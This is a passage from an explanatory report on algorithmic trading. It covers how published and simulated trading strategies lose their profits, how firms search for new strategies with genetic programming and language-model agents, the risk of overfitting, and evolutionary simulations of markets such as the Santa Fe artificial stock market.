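|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89% | +0.89% | +0.82% |
| Value investors | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
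| Trend followers | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |

The diagonal entries are all negative, which means every strategy does worse as it grows, but the effect is about 22 times as large for trend followers as for noise traders. The other entries are all positive, so each strategy benefits when either of the others grows, which ecologists call mutualism. This surprised the researchers at first. They think it happens because no easy profits are left at the equal-return point, so a strategy that grows past its share creates a mispricing that the other two can exploit.

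These relationships depend on how wealth is divided among the strategies. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, additional trend followers lower the value investors' returns, while additional value investors still raise the trend followers' returns, so the trend followers have become predators. Farmer earlier derived the Lotka-Volterra equations by assuming that such relationships stay fixed as capital moves, but Scholl and colleagues conclude that the simple form of those equations poorly approximates their market.

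They also built a food web by removing one strategy at a time and measuring how much the others' returns fell. A species' trophic level is one more than the average level of what it eats, so grass is at level one, zebras at two and lions at three. When the strategies earn equal returns, noise traders are at level one, value investors profit from them at level two, and trend followers profit from value investors at level three. If trend followers have 80% of the wealth, the food web becomes a circle, because noise traders then profit from the price swings trend followers cause. The simulated market spends long periods in both kinds of food web.

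With reinvestment back on, wealth drifted towards the equal-return point on average, but single runs wandered far from it. After 200 simulated years, the division of wealth was often more than 20% away from that point. This happens because skill takes so long to distinguish from luck, as the previous section described. Confirming that a strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than that of holding the market takes an estimated 400 years or so. Moving capital faster does not solve this, since reinvestment rates between 0.1 and 3 made little difference to how quickly wealth approached the equal-return point, and at a rate of 5 one of the funds almost always went bankrupt.

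In one simulated 200-year run, volatility and mispricing (the gap between the stock's price and its value) rose with trend followers' wealth and fell with value investors' wealth. The three groups' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. The worst instability came when value investors lost money suddenly while trend followers were still rich. Removing trend followers would not necessarily make the market calmer, because they also raise value investors' returns, and the two groups' wealth tended to rise and fall together. The percentages are based on over 50,000 daily observations, but these provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, because they come from a single run in which wealth changes slowly.

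Scholl and colleagues call this a toy model. It has one stock and three fixed strategies, which can't learn or be joined by new ones. They chose some of the settings so that each strategy would be profitable somewhere. The later simulation by Vié and Farmer has 21 stocks with real companies' accounts, and adds index funds, international funds and households, but its prices still don't match historical prices and are often in the thousands of dollars. Even so, the toy model shows that a strategy can lose its profits without being copied. Value investors' returns in the model depend heavily on noise traders' wealth, so those returns fall if noise traders leave, even if no other value investor has arrived.

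### What happened to published strategies

The best public data on alpha decay come from academic journals. Since the 1970s, researchers have published hundreds of "anomalies", company characteristics that seemed to predict which shares would do better, such as a low price relative to the company's accounts or a strong return over the past year. Each anomaly has a known publication date, after which anyone could trade on it.

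McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of US stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month during the period covered by the original study, 0.40% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.26% after publication. After they adjusted for differences between predictors, returns were 26% lower in the middle period and 58% lower after publication than in the original period.

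The gap before publication averaged 56 months. Few traders could have read the study during that time, so a decline in returns mostly reflects flaws in the original finding. Because some traders do see early drafts, McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that such flaws could explain. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to people trading on what they had read.

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, repeated the exercise with 241 anomalies in 39 countries from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, average monthly returns fell from 74 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 47 after the original sample period and to 29 after publication. No other country had a reliable decline. Average monthly returns abroad were 37 to 48 basis points in the original period and 42 to 56 after publication, depending on which markets Jacobs and Müller included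 and how they combined them.

Publication reduced profits in only one country, the United States, which is odd if the cause is traders copying published strategies. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers keep arbitrage money from moving freely into foreign markets. When they compared only larger companies and anomalies that had been similarly profitable in the United States and abroad, some decline also appeared in the other major markets. In one version it was between 25% and 38%, against roughly 80% in the United States, but the foreign decline was statistically reliable in only three of their twelve comparisons.

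The newest large estimate, from *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026), is less encouraging for anyone trading on these findings. It covers about 200 published anomalies in US stocks, with the data split at the end of 2005. The median anomaly earned 48 basis points a month before the split and 19 after it. Among roughly the 3,000 biggest stocks, it earned 26 before and 7 after. Seven basis points a month is about 1% a year before trading costs. According to earlier work by Chen and Velikov that Chen and Welch cite, a typical anomaly portfolio replaces about 40% of its holdings every month, which would cost about 20 basis points a month at fairly ordinary spreads.

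A few anomalies still looked profitable among larger stocks after 2005, with the best returning 66 basis points a month. Chen and Welch tested whether these returns were real or due to luck. If no anomaly had any real return, the t-statistics of 200 anomalies would still have a variance of 1 by chance. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of it reflected real differences. Shrinking every return accordingly leaves the best anomaly with about 6 basis points a month. The result covers only published strategies followed exactly as described, not those that use private data, combine many signals with machine learning or change their bets over time.

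### Telling the causes apart

All these studies find a decline in the United States, but each of the four causes could produce one. They leave different traces:

| Cause | What has changed | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | More capital follows the same strategy | More trading in the same shares, and the largest declines where trading is cheap |
| Adaptation by counterparties | Traders on the other side behave differently | Lower profit on trades with those traders, even with no new capital in the strategy |
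| Changed environment | Trading costs, rules or the mix of other traders | Many strategies declining together, whether or not anyone copied them |
| A discovery that was never real | Nothing | Returns missing immediately after the original sample, in earlier data and in other countries |

McLean and Pontiff found several signs of imitation. After publication, trading volume in the relevant shares rose by about 19%. Short selling was heavier in shares that a predictor marked as overpriced than in those it favoured, and this gap roughly tripled after publication. A predictor's returns moved with those of other unpublished predictors before publication and with those of published ones afterwards, as one would expect if the same funds had started trading all the published predictors. Predictors based on shares that are expensive or risky to trade also kept more of their returns.

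The evidence is more divided on whether the original discoveries were real. Returns in the first year after the original samples ended were about as high as before, which is surprising if the predictors were mostly accidents, although a single year gives a noisy estimate. Jacobs and Müller found that anomalies in foreign markets, in years after the original studies, were about two thirds as large as the original US results. Chance patterns in old US data should not reappear in later data from Germany or Japan. But they also describe contrary evidence from Linnainmaa and Roberts, who studied 36 US anomalies based on company accounts. Alphas were about 60% lower both in the years after the original sample and in the years before it. Imitation cannot explain the lower alphas in the earlier years, because the studies did not exist yet.

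*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) suggests that publication is a less important cause of declining returns. It compares published predictors with strategies that a computer picked from 29,000 combinations of accounting figures only because they had worked in the same past years. The two groups had similar returns afterwards, and published predictors lost about half their returns regardless of the theory offered to explain them. Economists would expect a return that compensates investors for risk to survive publication, since knowing about the risk does not remove it, but predictors with a risk-based explanation declined at least as much as the others. The computer's strategies declined without a journal article to advertise them. Overfitting, market-wide changes or traders who found the same patterns independently could explain this decline, and the comparison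 does not separate these causes.

A changed environment is the most natural explanation when many strategies decline in the same years. US exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions in 2001, electronic market making expanded, and trading became much cheaper. Chen and Welch put their dividing line at 2005 to capture this change, so their results mix its effects with those of publication. McLean and Pontiff compared published and unpublished predictors within the same month and still found a decline of 53% after publication. This is good evidence that cheaper trading was not the whole cause, but it doesn't rule out a change that happened to affect published predictors more.

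The date of publication is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper on the website of the fund manager CFM, finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how far anomalies' Sharpe ratios fell. The typical decline grew by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. More recent anomalies may attract capital faster, or researchers may have tested more ideas before finding them. The paper's other important variables point to overfitting. One is the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, since a more complicated formula can fit more chance patterns in the data.

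None of these studies can show much about how counterparties adapt. The market maker Kestrel, for example, lowers its quotes when it holds too many shares. A trader who works out this rule could sell to it at $10.00 until its ask drops to $9.98, then buy the shares back and keep two cents on each. Kestrel's profits would fall even though nobody had copied it and its capital was the same. Its owner might notice that prices now tended to move against it after a run of sales, or that the losses came from a few counterparties. To detect this, an outside researcher would need to know who was on each side of every trade. Scholl and colleagues point out that few people have studied real markets as ecologies because most researchers cannot get such data.

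Imitation has the most direct support as an explanation for the decline of published US anomalies, but its share of that decline is uncertain. McLean and Pontiff attribute 32 percentage points to it by assuming that flaws in the original findings show up fully before publication. The computer's strategies declined similarly, which gives some reason to doubt that so much of the decline depended on publication. A firm's best response depends on the cause. A strategy with too many copiers may still be worth running with less money, one that relied on cheap liquidity may recover when conditions change, and one that never really worked should be closed.

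### How long does a strategy last?

Trading firms know when and why they retired each strategy, but they keep most of these records private. Academic journals are a poor substitute because the anomalies they document are public and usually involve holding positions for a month or longer. A market-making firm's strategies are secret and may hold positions for seconds, so a ten-year decline in the returns to published anomalies is not reliable evidence about them.

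The lifetime of a fund or firm is also a poor guide to how long its strategies stay profitable. A fund can replace all its strategies and keep its name, or close while a strategy is still profitable, as Kestrel's owner did in the first section. A high-frequency firm may lose money because its competitors have become faster, even though its trading logic still works.

Companies that sell data or trading software sometimes quote a half-life for alpha, the time it takes to lose half its value. These figures are weak evidence unless the seller also explains which strategies it counted, how it measured their returns and how it treated those still running. If a firm has closed ten strategies after an average of 18 months, and 30 others are still profitable after four years, averaging only the closed ones gives a lifetime of 18 months, even though most of the firm's strategies have already lasted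 more than twice as long. The seller may also profit from the belief that old signals expire quickly, since it gives customers a reason to buy new ones.

A half-life also assumes that returns shrink by a constant percentage each year, but the returns on McLean and Pontiff's predictors did not. Compared with the original period, monthly returns were just over 20 basis points lower in the first two years after publication. They were 41 basis points lower in the third year, 43 in the fourth, 21 in the fifth and 34 after that. These yearly estimates are noisy, but they give little support for a smooth decline.

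Research on AI-based strategies has the same difficulties, with even shorter records. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tests TimesFM, a forecasting foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data that users can adapt to their own tasks. The researchers retrained it every week on the latest 12 months of market data. Its Sharpe ratio fell steadily between early 2023 and early 2025, which they interpret as the market absorbing the model's signals. The decline did not speed up noticeably when the model or its successor became public, although it should have if other traders were simply imitating the strategy. Weekly retraining makes an outdated model a less likely explanation, but two years is too short to rule out bad luck.

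*AlphaAgent* (2025) tracks older signals for five years on the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares. The correlation between each signal's predictions and later returns started between 0.022 and 0.036 and fell almost to zero. For signals from the paper's own system, which uses large language models, the correlation stayed at about 0.02. The paper attributes one of the declines to overfitting and the others to wide adoption, but it does not measure how many investors used the signals. The paper's purpose is to promote the new system, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

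Even a firm with complete records may struggle to tell when a slow strategy has decayed. If its true Sharpe ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.75, the firm needs about 14 years of independent returns before the change and another 14 after it for the difference to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. A high-frequency strategy whose Sharpe ratio falls from 10 to 5 needs only about four months on each side of the change. Alpha decay is therefore easiest to measure in fast strategies, but firms keep those results secret, which leaves the public to study slow ones.

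## How do firms create and choose new algorithms?

Profitable strategies become less profitable, so a trading firm has to keep producing new ones. It tests candidates in stages, each slower and more realistic than the last, and most never trade with real money. How the firm runs these tests largely determines whether the strategies it chooses are good or just lucky.

### From idea to withdrawal

The cycle starts with an idea about why some prices should be predictable, such as that investors are slow to notice good results from obscure companies. Researchers then collect data and check when each figure became public. If a company reported its 2024 profits in March 2025, a backtest (a simulation of trading on past data) that uses them to pick shares in January 2025 will show gains that nobody could have made. Next, the researchers turn the idea into a formula, called a signal, that scores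 each asset by its expected return, and they backtest it.

A signal that passes its backtest moves to simulated trading, where the program receives live prices but sends no real orders. This exposes late data and faulty code. It can't reveal market impact, because other traders can't react to orders that were never sent. The firm therefore also tests the algorithm with a small amount of real money, like the $1 million behind each surviving version of Kestrel. If real trading costs are close to what the backtest assumed, the firm adds capital in stages. It then retrains the algorithm as new data arrive, and eventually withdraws it.

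Software can already do much of the work that comes before live trading. *QRAFTI* (Lim, Muthuraman and Sury, 2026) describes agents that build and test signals, replicate published ones and write research reports. In *AQuA* (2026), a manager program assigns tasks to six specialist agents, which clean the data, search market history for notable events, propose signals, score them, trade them in simulation and record the outcome. People may still decide which signals to keep. In *Auto-Alpha* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a language model looks for errors, such as the use of future data, in signals for Chinese shares, but a person must approve each signal before it enters the library.

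Public documents say little about how often firms retrain their trading models, but research papers do give schedules for the systems they describe. The forecasting model in *Trading with the Devil* was retrained weekly, while Cai and colleagues' program recalculates the weight of each signal every 20 trading days, using up to 252 days of past results. A shorter history lets a model adapt more quickly, but luck has more influence on what it learns.

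Firms face a similar trade-off when deciding whether to withdraw a strategy. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 16% chance of earning less than the risk-free rate in any given year. A firm that closes any strategy after one such year will therefore discard about a sixth of these good strategies each year, and still keep half of those with a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

### Breeding rules by genetic programming

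Automated search is much older than language models. In genetic programming, a computer evolves a population of trading rules:

1. It creates random rules. One might be "buy if the price is above its 50-day average and volume is above its 10-day average", and another "buy if the price has fallen 3% in five days".
2. It gives each rule a fitness score, such as its return on past data.
3. It chooses parents, favouring rules with high scores.
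4. It makes new rules by crossover, which swaps parts of two parents. Swapping the volume condition for the other rule's condition produces "buy if the price is above its 50-day average and has fallen 3% in five days".
5. It applies mutation, a small random change such as replacing the 50-day average with a 20-day one. The new rules then replace weak ones, and the process returns to the second step.

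*High frequency trading from an evolutionary perspective* (Manahov, Hudson and Urquhart, 2019) applies this process to millisecond prices for Apple, Exxon Mobil and Google. Each of up to 100,000 artificial traders has one rule and starts with $100,000. The fitness score is a recent return over a moving window, so a rule's old successes eventually stop counting. Only a small part of the population changes at a time. The paper claims that building the model gradually prevents overfitting to historical data. That claim is too strong, because a rule can fit chance patterns in recent prices as easily as in older ones.

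The early results were mixed. As Manahov and colleagues recount, Allen and Karjalainen (1999) evolved rules for the S&P 500 index using daily data from 1928 to 1995. When tested on data the search had not used, the rules earned no more after trading costs than buying and holding the index. Allen and Karjalainen thought their basic algorithm might partly explain this result. In 1997, Neely and colleagues reported excess returns in six exchange rates, but when Neely and Weller later used half-hourly currency prices, they found no profit.

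### Search with language models

Genetic programming mutates trading rules at random, whereas a language model can propose changes based on reasoning about why, for example, a 20-day average might work better than a 50-day one. The model writes a trading idea and the code to test it, a backtest scores the code, and the model uses the score to decide what to try next.

In one run described by Cai and colleagues, an agent tested the idea that investors are slow to notice when a neglected company starts to generate more sales from its assets. The agent ranked companies by this improvement and by how little attention they received, then multiplied the two ranks. After seeing the backtests, it tried newer data and different time windows, and shortened the period for measuring attention from about 60 days to 10. Over the main sequence of six versions, the backtested Sharpe ratio rose from 3.19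 to 3.61.

*R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) automates a longer loop. Its system can improve either the signals or the forecasting model that combines them. After each round, a statistical rule chooses between the two, favouring whichever seems more promising but sometimes trying the other. The system rejects a new signal as a duplicate only if its correlation with an existing one is at least 0.99, so near-copies can pass. One 12-hour run made 44 attempts, of which 24 were valid and eight entered the set of best solutions. The reported cost was under $10.

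*AlphaAgent* does more to prevent copying. Its three agents propose ideas, turn them into formulas and test the results. The system penalizes formulas that are long or share large parts with known ones, and a language model checks that each formula matches the idea behind it. With these constraints, 29% of signals reached a target return, compared with 16% without them.

*QuantEvolve* (Yun, Lee and Jeon, 2025) uses language models to evolve a population of trading strategies. It sorts the strategies into a grid by features such as type, risk and trading frequency, and keeps only the best one in each cell. A cautious strategy can therefore survive without outscoring an aggressive one, much as species in different niches can coexist. Generating each new strategy takes five to ten calls to a language model.

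After trading costs, all three systems beat the methods their developers compared them with. The information ratio in this table is like a Sharpe ratio, but it measures return relative to a benchmark such as a market index.

| System | Market | Test period | Result | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CSI 500 (China) | January 2024–June 2025 | Information ratio 2.17 | 0.69 |
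| Li and colleagues | Nasdaq 100 (US) | January 2024–June 2025 | Information ratio 1.77 | 0.59 |
| *AlphaAgent* | CSI 500 | 2021–2024 | Information ratio 1.49 | 0.62 |
| *AlphaAgent* | S&P 500 (US) | 2021–2024 | Information ratio 1.05 | 0.26 |
| Yun and colleagues | Six large US companies | August 2022–July 2025 | Sharpe ratio 1.52 | 1.22 |

The developers chose the rival systems and ran them themselves, which can greatly affect the results. *AlphaAgent* compares its system with RD-Agent, which comes from the same project as Li and colleagues' newer system. RD-Agent's information ratio on the CSI 500 was only 0.07 in that test, compared with 2.17 for the newer system in Li and colleagues' own test. The tests used different years and language models, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither is a good guide to what another user would earn.

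*QuantEvolve* tests its strategies on Apple, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Tesla, which were already known by 2025 to be among the most successful companies of the previous decade. Holding equal amounts of the six stocks would have earned 129% over the three test years, while the evolved strategy earned 256%. Because all the methods traded the same stocks, the evolved strategy's advantage over the others is more informative than its total return.

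More search did not reliably produce better strategies. When Yun and colleagues tested a grid with a single cell, so that all strategies competed directly, the Sharpe ratio on test data fell from 1.24 early in the search to 1.12 at generation 150. In their futures experiment, which ran to generation 100, generation 20 did better on test data than any later generation. Cai and colleagues found that 43 of 73 refined signals scored lower than their parents.

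### Why faster search finds more false winners

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 worthless strategies, with independent returns, on five years of data. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but their measured annual ratios vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best strategy therefore has an expected measured Sharpe ratio of 3.24/√5, or about 1.45, which would look excellent.

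The expected Sharpe ratio of the best worthless strategy rises with the number tested and falls with the length of the record:

| Strategies tested | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 | 0.86 |

Similar strategies count as fewer independent attempts. Kestrel's 400 versions differed in only two settings, so their results would have been closely correlated. If they were equivalent to ten independent strategies, luck alone would give the best of them an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 over the two-year backtest.

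Faster search can also reduce the proportion of good strategies among those a firm keeps. For example, a team might test 100 ideas on five years of data and keep those with a t-statistic of at least 2. If five of the ideas have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest are worthless, about three good ones and two worthless ones pass. An automated system might then let the team test 10,000 ideas, but only 50 would be good because the team had already tried the most promising ones. About 30 good ideas and 226 worthless ones would pass. The team would have ten times as many good strategies as before, but they would make up only 12% of what it keeps, down from 58%.

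The deflated Sharpe ratio, introduced by David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado in 2014, adjusts for the size of the search:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)·SR²/4) ]

SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, and SR₀ is the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone, as in the table above but per period. T is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The skewness, s, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis, k, is high when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis lower the score of strategies like the crash insurance in the second section, if the record includes some of their large losses.

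If the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years of ordinary daily returns, its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.89, below the usual 0.95 standard. The test is demanding because it checks whether the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is higher than the 1.45 that luck would be expected to produce. Only about 0.4% of searches among 1,000 worthless strategies would find one with a measured Sharpe ratio of 2 or more.

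The calculation requires the number of strategies the firm tried, which is harder to count when the search is automated. Cai and colleagues report 420 attempts in the later stage of their research, of which they kept 62. But one attempt can involve many backtests, and they acknowledge that their limit on the agent's iterations is not a strict count of backtests. A language model also draws on published research, so the first idea it proposes may already have been selected from thousands that other people tested.

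### Keeping the test data unseen

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by holding some data back. They build strategies on a training period, choose among them on a later validation period, and use the final test period once to estimate how the chosen strategy will perform. If they look at the test results and then change the strategy or pick a different one, the test period has become part of the search. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) warns that agents that learn from their own results can overfit to past validation periods in the same way.

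In *QuantEvolve*, the futures strategy that performed best on the test data came from generation 20. A firm running the search in 2022 could have benefited only if it had also chosen that generation based on the validation data. *AlphaAgent* plots its signals' scores on the test period after each of the first five rounds of search. If those scores influenced which signals the researchers kept from their 100 rounds, the reported results would be too high. The best of 100 worthless, independent strategies would have an expected ratio of about 1.25 over four years, close to the 1.49 that *AlphaAgent* reports for China.

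Cai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their portfolio of 105 signals earned 16.81% a year after costs from 2020 to late 2026, compared with 1.71% for an index of Chinese shares that excludes dividends. But they selected the signals using data that included those years, and they call the result retrospective. Other studies disclose less about their methods. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading systems and found that time-ordered data splits were reported for 50, trading costs for 47, and controls for survivorship bias for 48. Survivorship bias is the error of testing only on companies known in hindsight to have survived.

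Language models create a further problem because their training text may describe the test period. A model trained on text about Nvidia's rise in 2023 may propose rules that would have bought Nvidia, even if the researchers never give it prices from that year. *QuantEvolve* uses two models released in 2025, after most of its test period had passed. *AlphaAgent* is less exposed to this risk because it uses GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ended in 2021.

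Li and colleagues first tested their system on data from 2017 to 2020, a period their models' training data could have covered. They later added the test shown in the table, which begins after, or close to, the end of the models' training data. They also argue that their system limits leakage by showing the model only descriptions of the data, without prices or dates. This helps, but a model may still favour a type of signal because it was trained on a 2021 article reporting that such signals had worked in the previous four years.

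Only data that don't exist yet are certain to be new to both researchers and models, which is a good reason for firms to use simulated trading and small live allocations. These tests cannot run faster than the market. Li and colleagues' system can make 44 attempts in half a day, but a slow strategy may still need years of live returns before firms can tell whether it is more than lucky. Automated search therefore helps most with fast strategies, while for slow ones it mainly adds candidates that must wait for reliable evidence.

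### Has it become cheaper to enter the market?

Coding agents, which write and fix software from plain-language instructions, may let people outside the industry build their own trading systems. The best-known claim comes from CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, an April 2026 commentary by a hydrologist who had never traded before. The hydrologist used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a 50-module system that reads news and social media, estimates probabilities, sizes its bets by the Kelly rule and trades around the clock on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on future events.

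This is one person's report, and it includes no trading results. It supports the claim that a beginner can now get working software quickly, but not that the software makes money. The author calls the system competitive without comparing it with anything.

CNA also writes that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are reportedly bots, but it names no source, and a list of the most profitable accounts does not show how many bots lost money. It also reports that AI agents operate more than 30% of Polymarket's wallets, citing the analytics platform LayerHub, "based on CoinDesk's data". CoinDesk is a news outlet, and CNA does not explain how anyone distinguished an AI agent from a simpler bot or a person. One trader can also have many wallets, so even an accurate count would not show how much of the money belongs to bots.

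The research systems provide better evidence that some costs have fallen. Li and colleagues reported a cost of under $10, and *AlphaAgent* used an inexpensive language model, an open-source backtesting program and share prices from Yahoo Finance and Baostock, a Chinese data provider. A student could afford to repeat much of this work. The savings are smaller for a high-frequency firm, which still needs fast connections, detailed data and enough capital to cover losses from its mistakes.

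Cheaper entry would still reduce profits where software and research are the main costs. In the previous section's example, with running costs of $10 million a year, the market could support seven firms using the same strategy, each earning a return of 1.5%. If those costs fell to $1 million, 25 firms could cover them, and the return would drop below 0.5%.

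## What happens when trading algorithms evolve in simulation?

In a backtest, the recorded prices do not respond to the strategy being tested. Suppose Kestrel's engineers backtest a version that quotes one cent closer to the mid-price than its rivals did. It wins nearly every trade because the rivals' recorded quotes cannot change in response. In a live market, the rivals would soon respond, and Kestrel might end up with its old share of the trades and a narrower spread. A backtest cannot show coevolution, in which a change in one strategy affects which changes are profitable for the others.

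A simulated market can show how trading algorithms evolve. It needs a matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers and sets the price, and a population of traders that adapt to their results. Each order then affects the prices that all other traders face. The three-strategy market of Scholl and colleagues works this way, but only capital moves between the strategies, which stay fixed. Other simulations let the strategies change too.

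### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

In the late 1980s, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, began building a stock market populated by learning programs. LeBaron recalls in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* that the team wanted a "continually coevolving soup of strategies" and tried to build in as little as possible.

Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, describe a version with 25 traders, one stock and a bond that pays fixed interest. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, and each rule has a condition and a forecast. For example, a rule might apply only when the price is above its average over the last five periods, and predict that the next period's price plus dividend will be 2% higher than this period's. In each period, a trader finds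 the rules whose conditions hold, combines the forecasts of the most accurate ones, and works out how many shares to hold:

shares wanted = (forecast − price × (1 + r)) / (λσ²)

Here r is the interest rate, λ is the trader's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the forecast, which the trader estimates from past errors. If the price is 100, r is 5% and λσ² is 2, a trader who forecasts 107 wants one share, and a trader who forecasts 109 wants two. The price settles where total demand equals the number of shares. The traders then compare their forecasts with the outcome and update their estimates of each rule's accuracy.

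A genetic algorithm replaces each trader's worst rules with mutated copies and combinations of better ones. Arthur and colleagues compared markets where this happened every 1,000 periods on average with markets where it happened every 250. They ran each kind 25 times, for 250,000 periods a run.

With slow learning, the traders' forecasts converged on those that standard theory prescribes, and few shares changed hands. With faster learning, trading volume was about three times as high, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared, and many rules came to depend on price trends. Arthur and colleagues think such rules can reinforce one another. If several traders happen to have rules that predict a rising price will keep rising, their purchases help push it up, which makes the rules look accurate.

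*The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* (Ehrentreich, 2002) attributes part of this result to a design flaw. Each rule has a slot for every possible condition, and most slots are empty. When the program mutated an empty slot, it put a condition there two times out of three. When it mutated a filled slot, it left a condition there only one time in three. So if 5% of slots are filled, about 65% of the slots that mutate end up with a condition. Mutation added conditions whether or not they helped, and faster learning meant more mutation.

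After Ehrentreich corrected the flaw, trend-based rules died out at every learning speed. His traders eventually ignored all the conditions, which was sensible because the random dividends contained no lasting pattern. When he gave them dividends that followed a regular cycle, they used some conditions heavily and forecast much better.

Learning speed still affected prices in the corrected market, but only when learning was much faster. The table compares the corrected market with the original, using the original's published results from *Time series properties of an artificial stock market* (LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, 1999). Excess kurtosis is kurtosis above that of a normal distribution. Volatility clustering is the tendency of large price moves to follow one another.

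| Average periods between new rules | Version | Excess kurtosis | Trading volume | Runs with detectable volatility clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Original | 0.072 | 0.355 | 44% |
| 1,000 | Corrected | 0.004 | 0.244 | 20% |
| 250 | Original | 0.320 | 0.706 | 100% |
| 250 | Corrected | 0.001 | 0.271 | 40% |
| 20 | Corrected | 0.050 | 0.876 | 48% |
| 1 | Corrected | 9.046 | 1.359 | 100% |

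*Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) argues that what matters is how fast new rules arrive relative to how fast traders update their view of existing ones. On this reading, the simulated market is turbulent only because rules arrive too fast for anyone to evaluate them. The same thing could happen in a real market if firms replaced slow strategies every few months, since it can take years of returns to tell whether such a strategy does better than chance. The review adds that trend-following can become competitive again if traders' expectations vary more.

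### Traders evolved from scratch

In *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019) evolved traders in an artificial market and then tested the best on real currency prices. Six kinds of trader in this market follow fixed rules. Among these traders are market makers, momentum traders (who buy after price rises) and fundamental-value traders (who buy below a fixed price and sell above it). The seventh kind is a small neural network with 383 adjustable numbers. It receives the latest changes in the price, in the volume of waiting orders and in its own cash, shares and profit. From these it decides whether to buy or sell, how much, and at what price.

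In each generation, 24 separate markets ran for 500 steps, with two to ten networks in each. After each generation, the program drew 17 networks at random, ranked them by profit and kept one. The most profitable had a 1/2 chance of being kept, the next a 1/4 chance, the next 1/8, and so on. Slightly altered copies of the chosen network replaced the other 16. The researchers continued for 100 generations and repeated the whole process 100 times.

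The networks began as random and unprofitable. Their average wealth rose quickly for about ten generations and levelled off around generation 40. Fundamental-value traders went from the most profitable kind to the second worst, and momentum traders were the only fixed kind that still made money in several later generations.

By generation 10, prices also trended strongly. In a random walk, the average squared distance that a price moves grows in proportion to time. In the simulation, it grew in proportion to time raised to the power of 1.8, close to the power of 2 for a price moving steadily in one direction. The networks had helped to create these trends, which may be why the momentum traders did relatively well.

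Dewhurst and colleagues backtested the best networks from generation 10 on the euro and the pound against the dollar. They chose the five that earned the most between 2010 and 2015, then tested them on later data, up to 2019. The five earned an average of about $0.27 per trial of roughly 16 trading days, and the estimated range for that average was well above zero.

This is some evidence that the five networks had found a pattern in currency prices, but much weaker evidence that evolution in the artificial market was responsible. As a group, the evolved networks were hard to distinguish from 20 random ones, with only a 76% probability that their true average profit was higher. Most of the improvement came from picking the five that did best on years of real prices. To isolate the effect of evolution, the researchers would need to put a large set of random networks through the same selection.

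The backtest also leaves out trading costs. Dewhurst and colleagues argue that constant costs matter less as positions grow, but a trader pays the bid-ask spread on every unit it buys or sells. If a network traded one contract at each of a trial's 100,000 ten-second steps, a cost of three millionths of a dollar per contract would wipe out the average profit. Real order-book data were too expensive for the researchers, so they gave the networks simulated order volumes that matched each real price change. They acknowledge that none of the networks has traded in a live market.

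### How the selection rule affects volatility

Dewhurst also led *Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets*, which keeps the traders simple and varies how the market removes them. Its 100 traders place random orders. Each has three settings: how often it buys instead of selling, how many shares it trades, and how far from the current price its orders can fall.

One selection rule removes the least profitable 10% of traders, as if investors withdrew money from the worst funds without favoring the best. Another draws ten traders at random and keeps each with a probability equal to its share of the group's total profit, as if investors allocated money in proportion to past success. A third uses each of these rules half the time. Most new traders resemble the survivors.

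Removing the worst 10% of traders produced average profits about ten times as high as those under the mixed rule, which came second. The traders' orders also became smaller and closer to the current price over time. Under the proportional rule, neither change occurred and prices were more volatile. Volatility closely tracked how widely the surviving traders scattered their orders.

A designer who chooses a selection rule for convenience may also affect how volatile the simulated market is. This is a safer conclusion than that investors who chase winners make markets unstable, because the proportional rule removes many successful traders, which real investors have no reason to do. The ten traders' chances of survival add up to one, so the rule keeps only about one of them on average, even if all ten are doing well.

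### Measuring progress when every rival is changing

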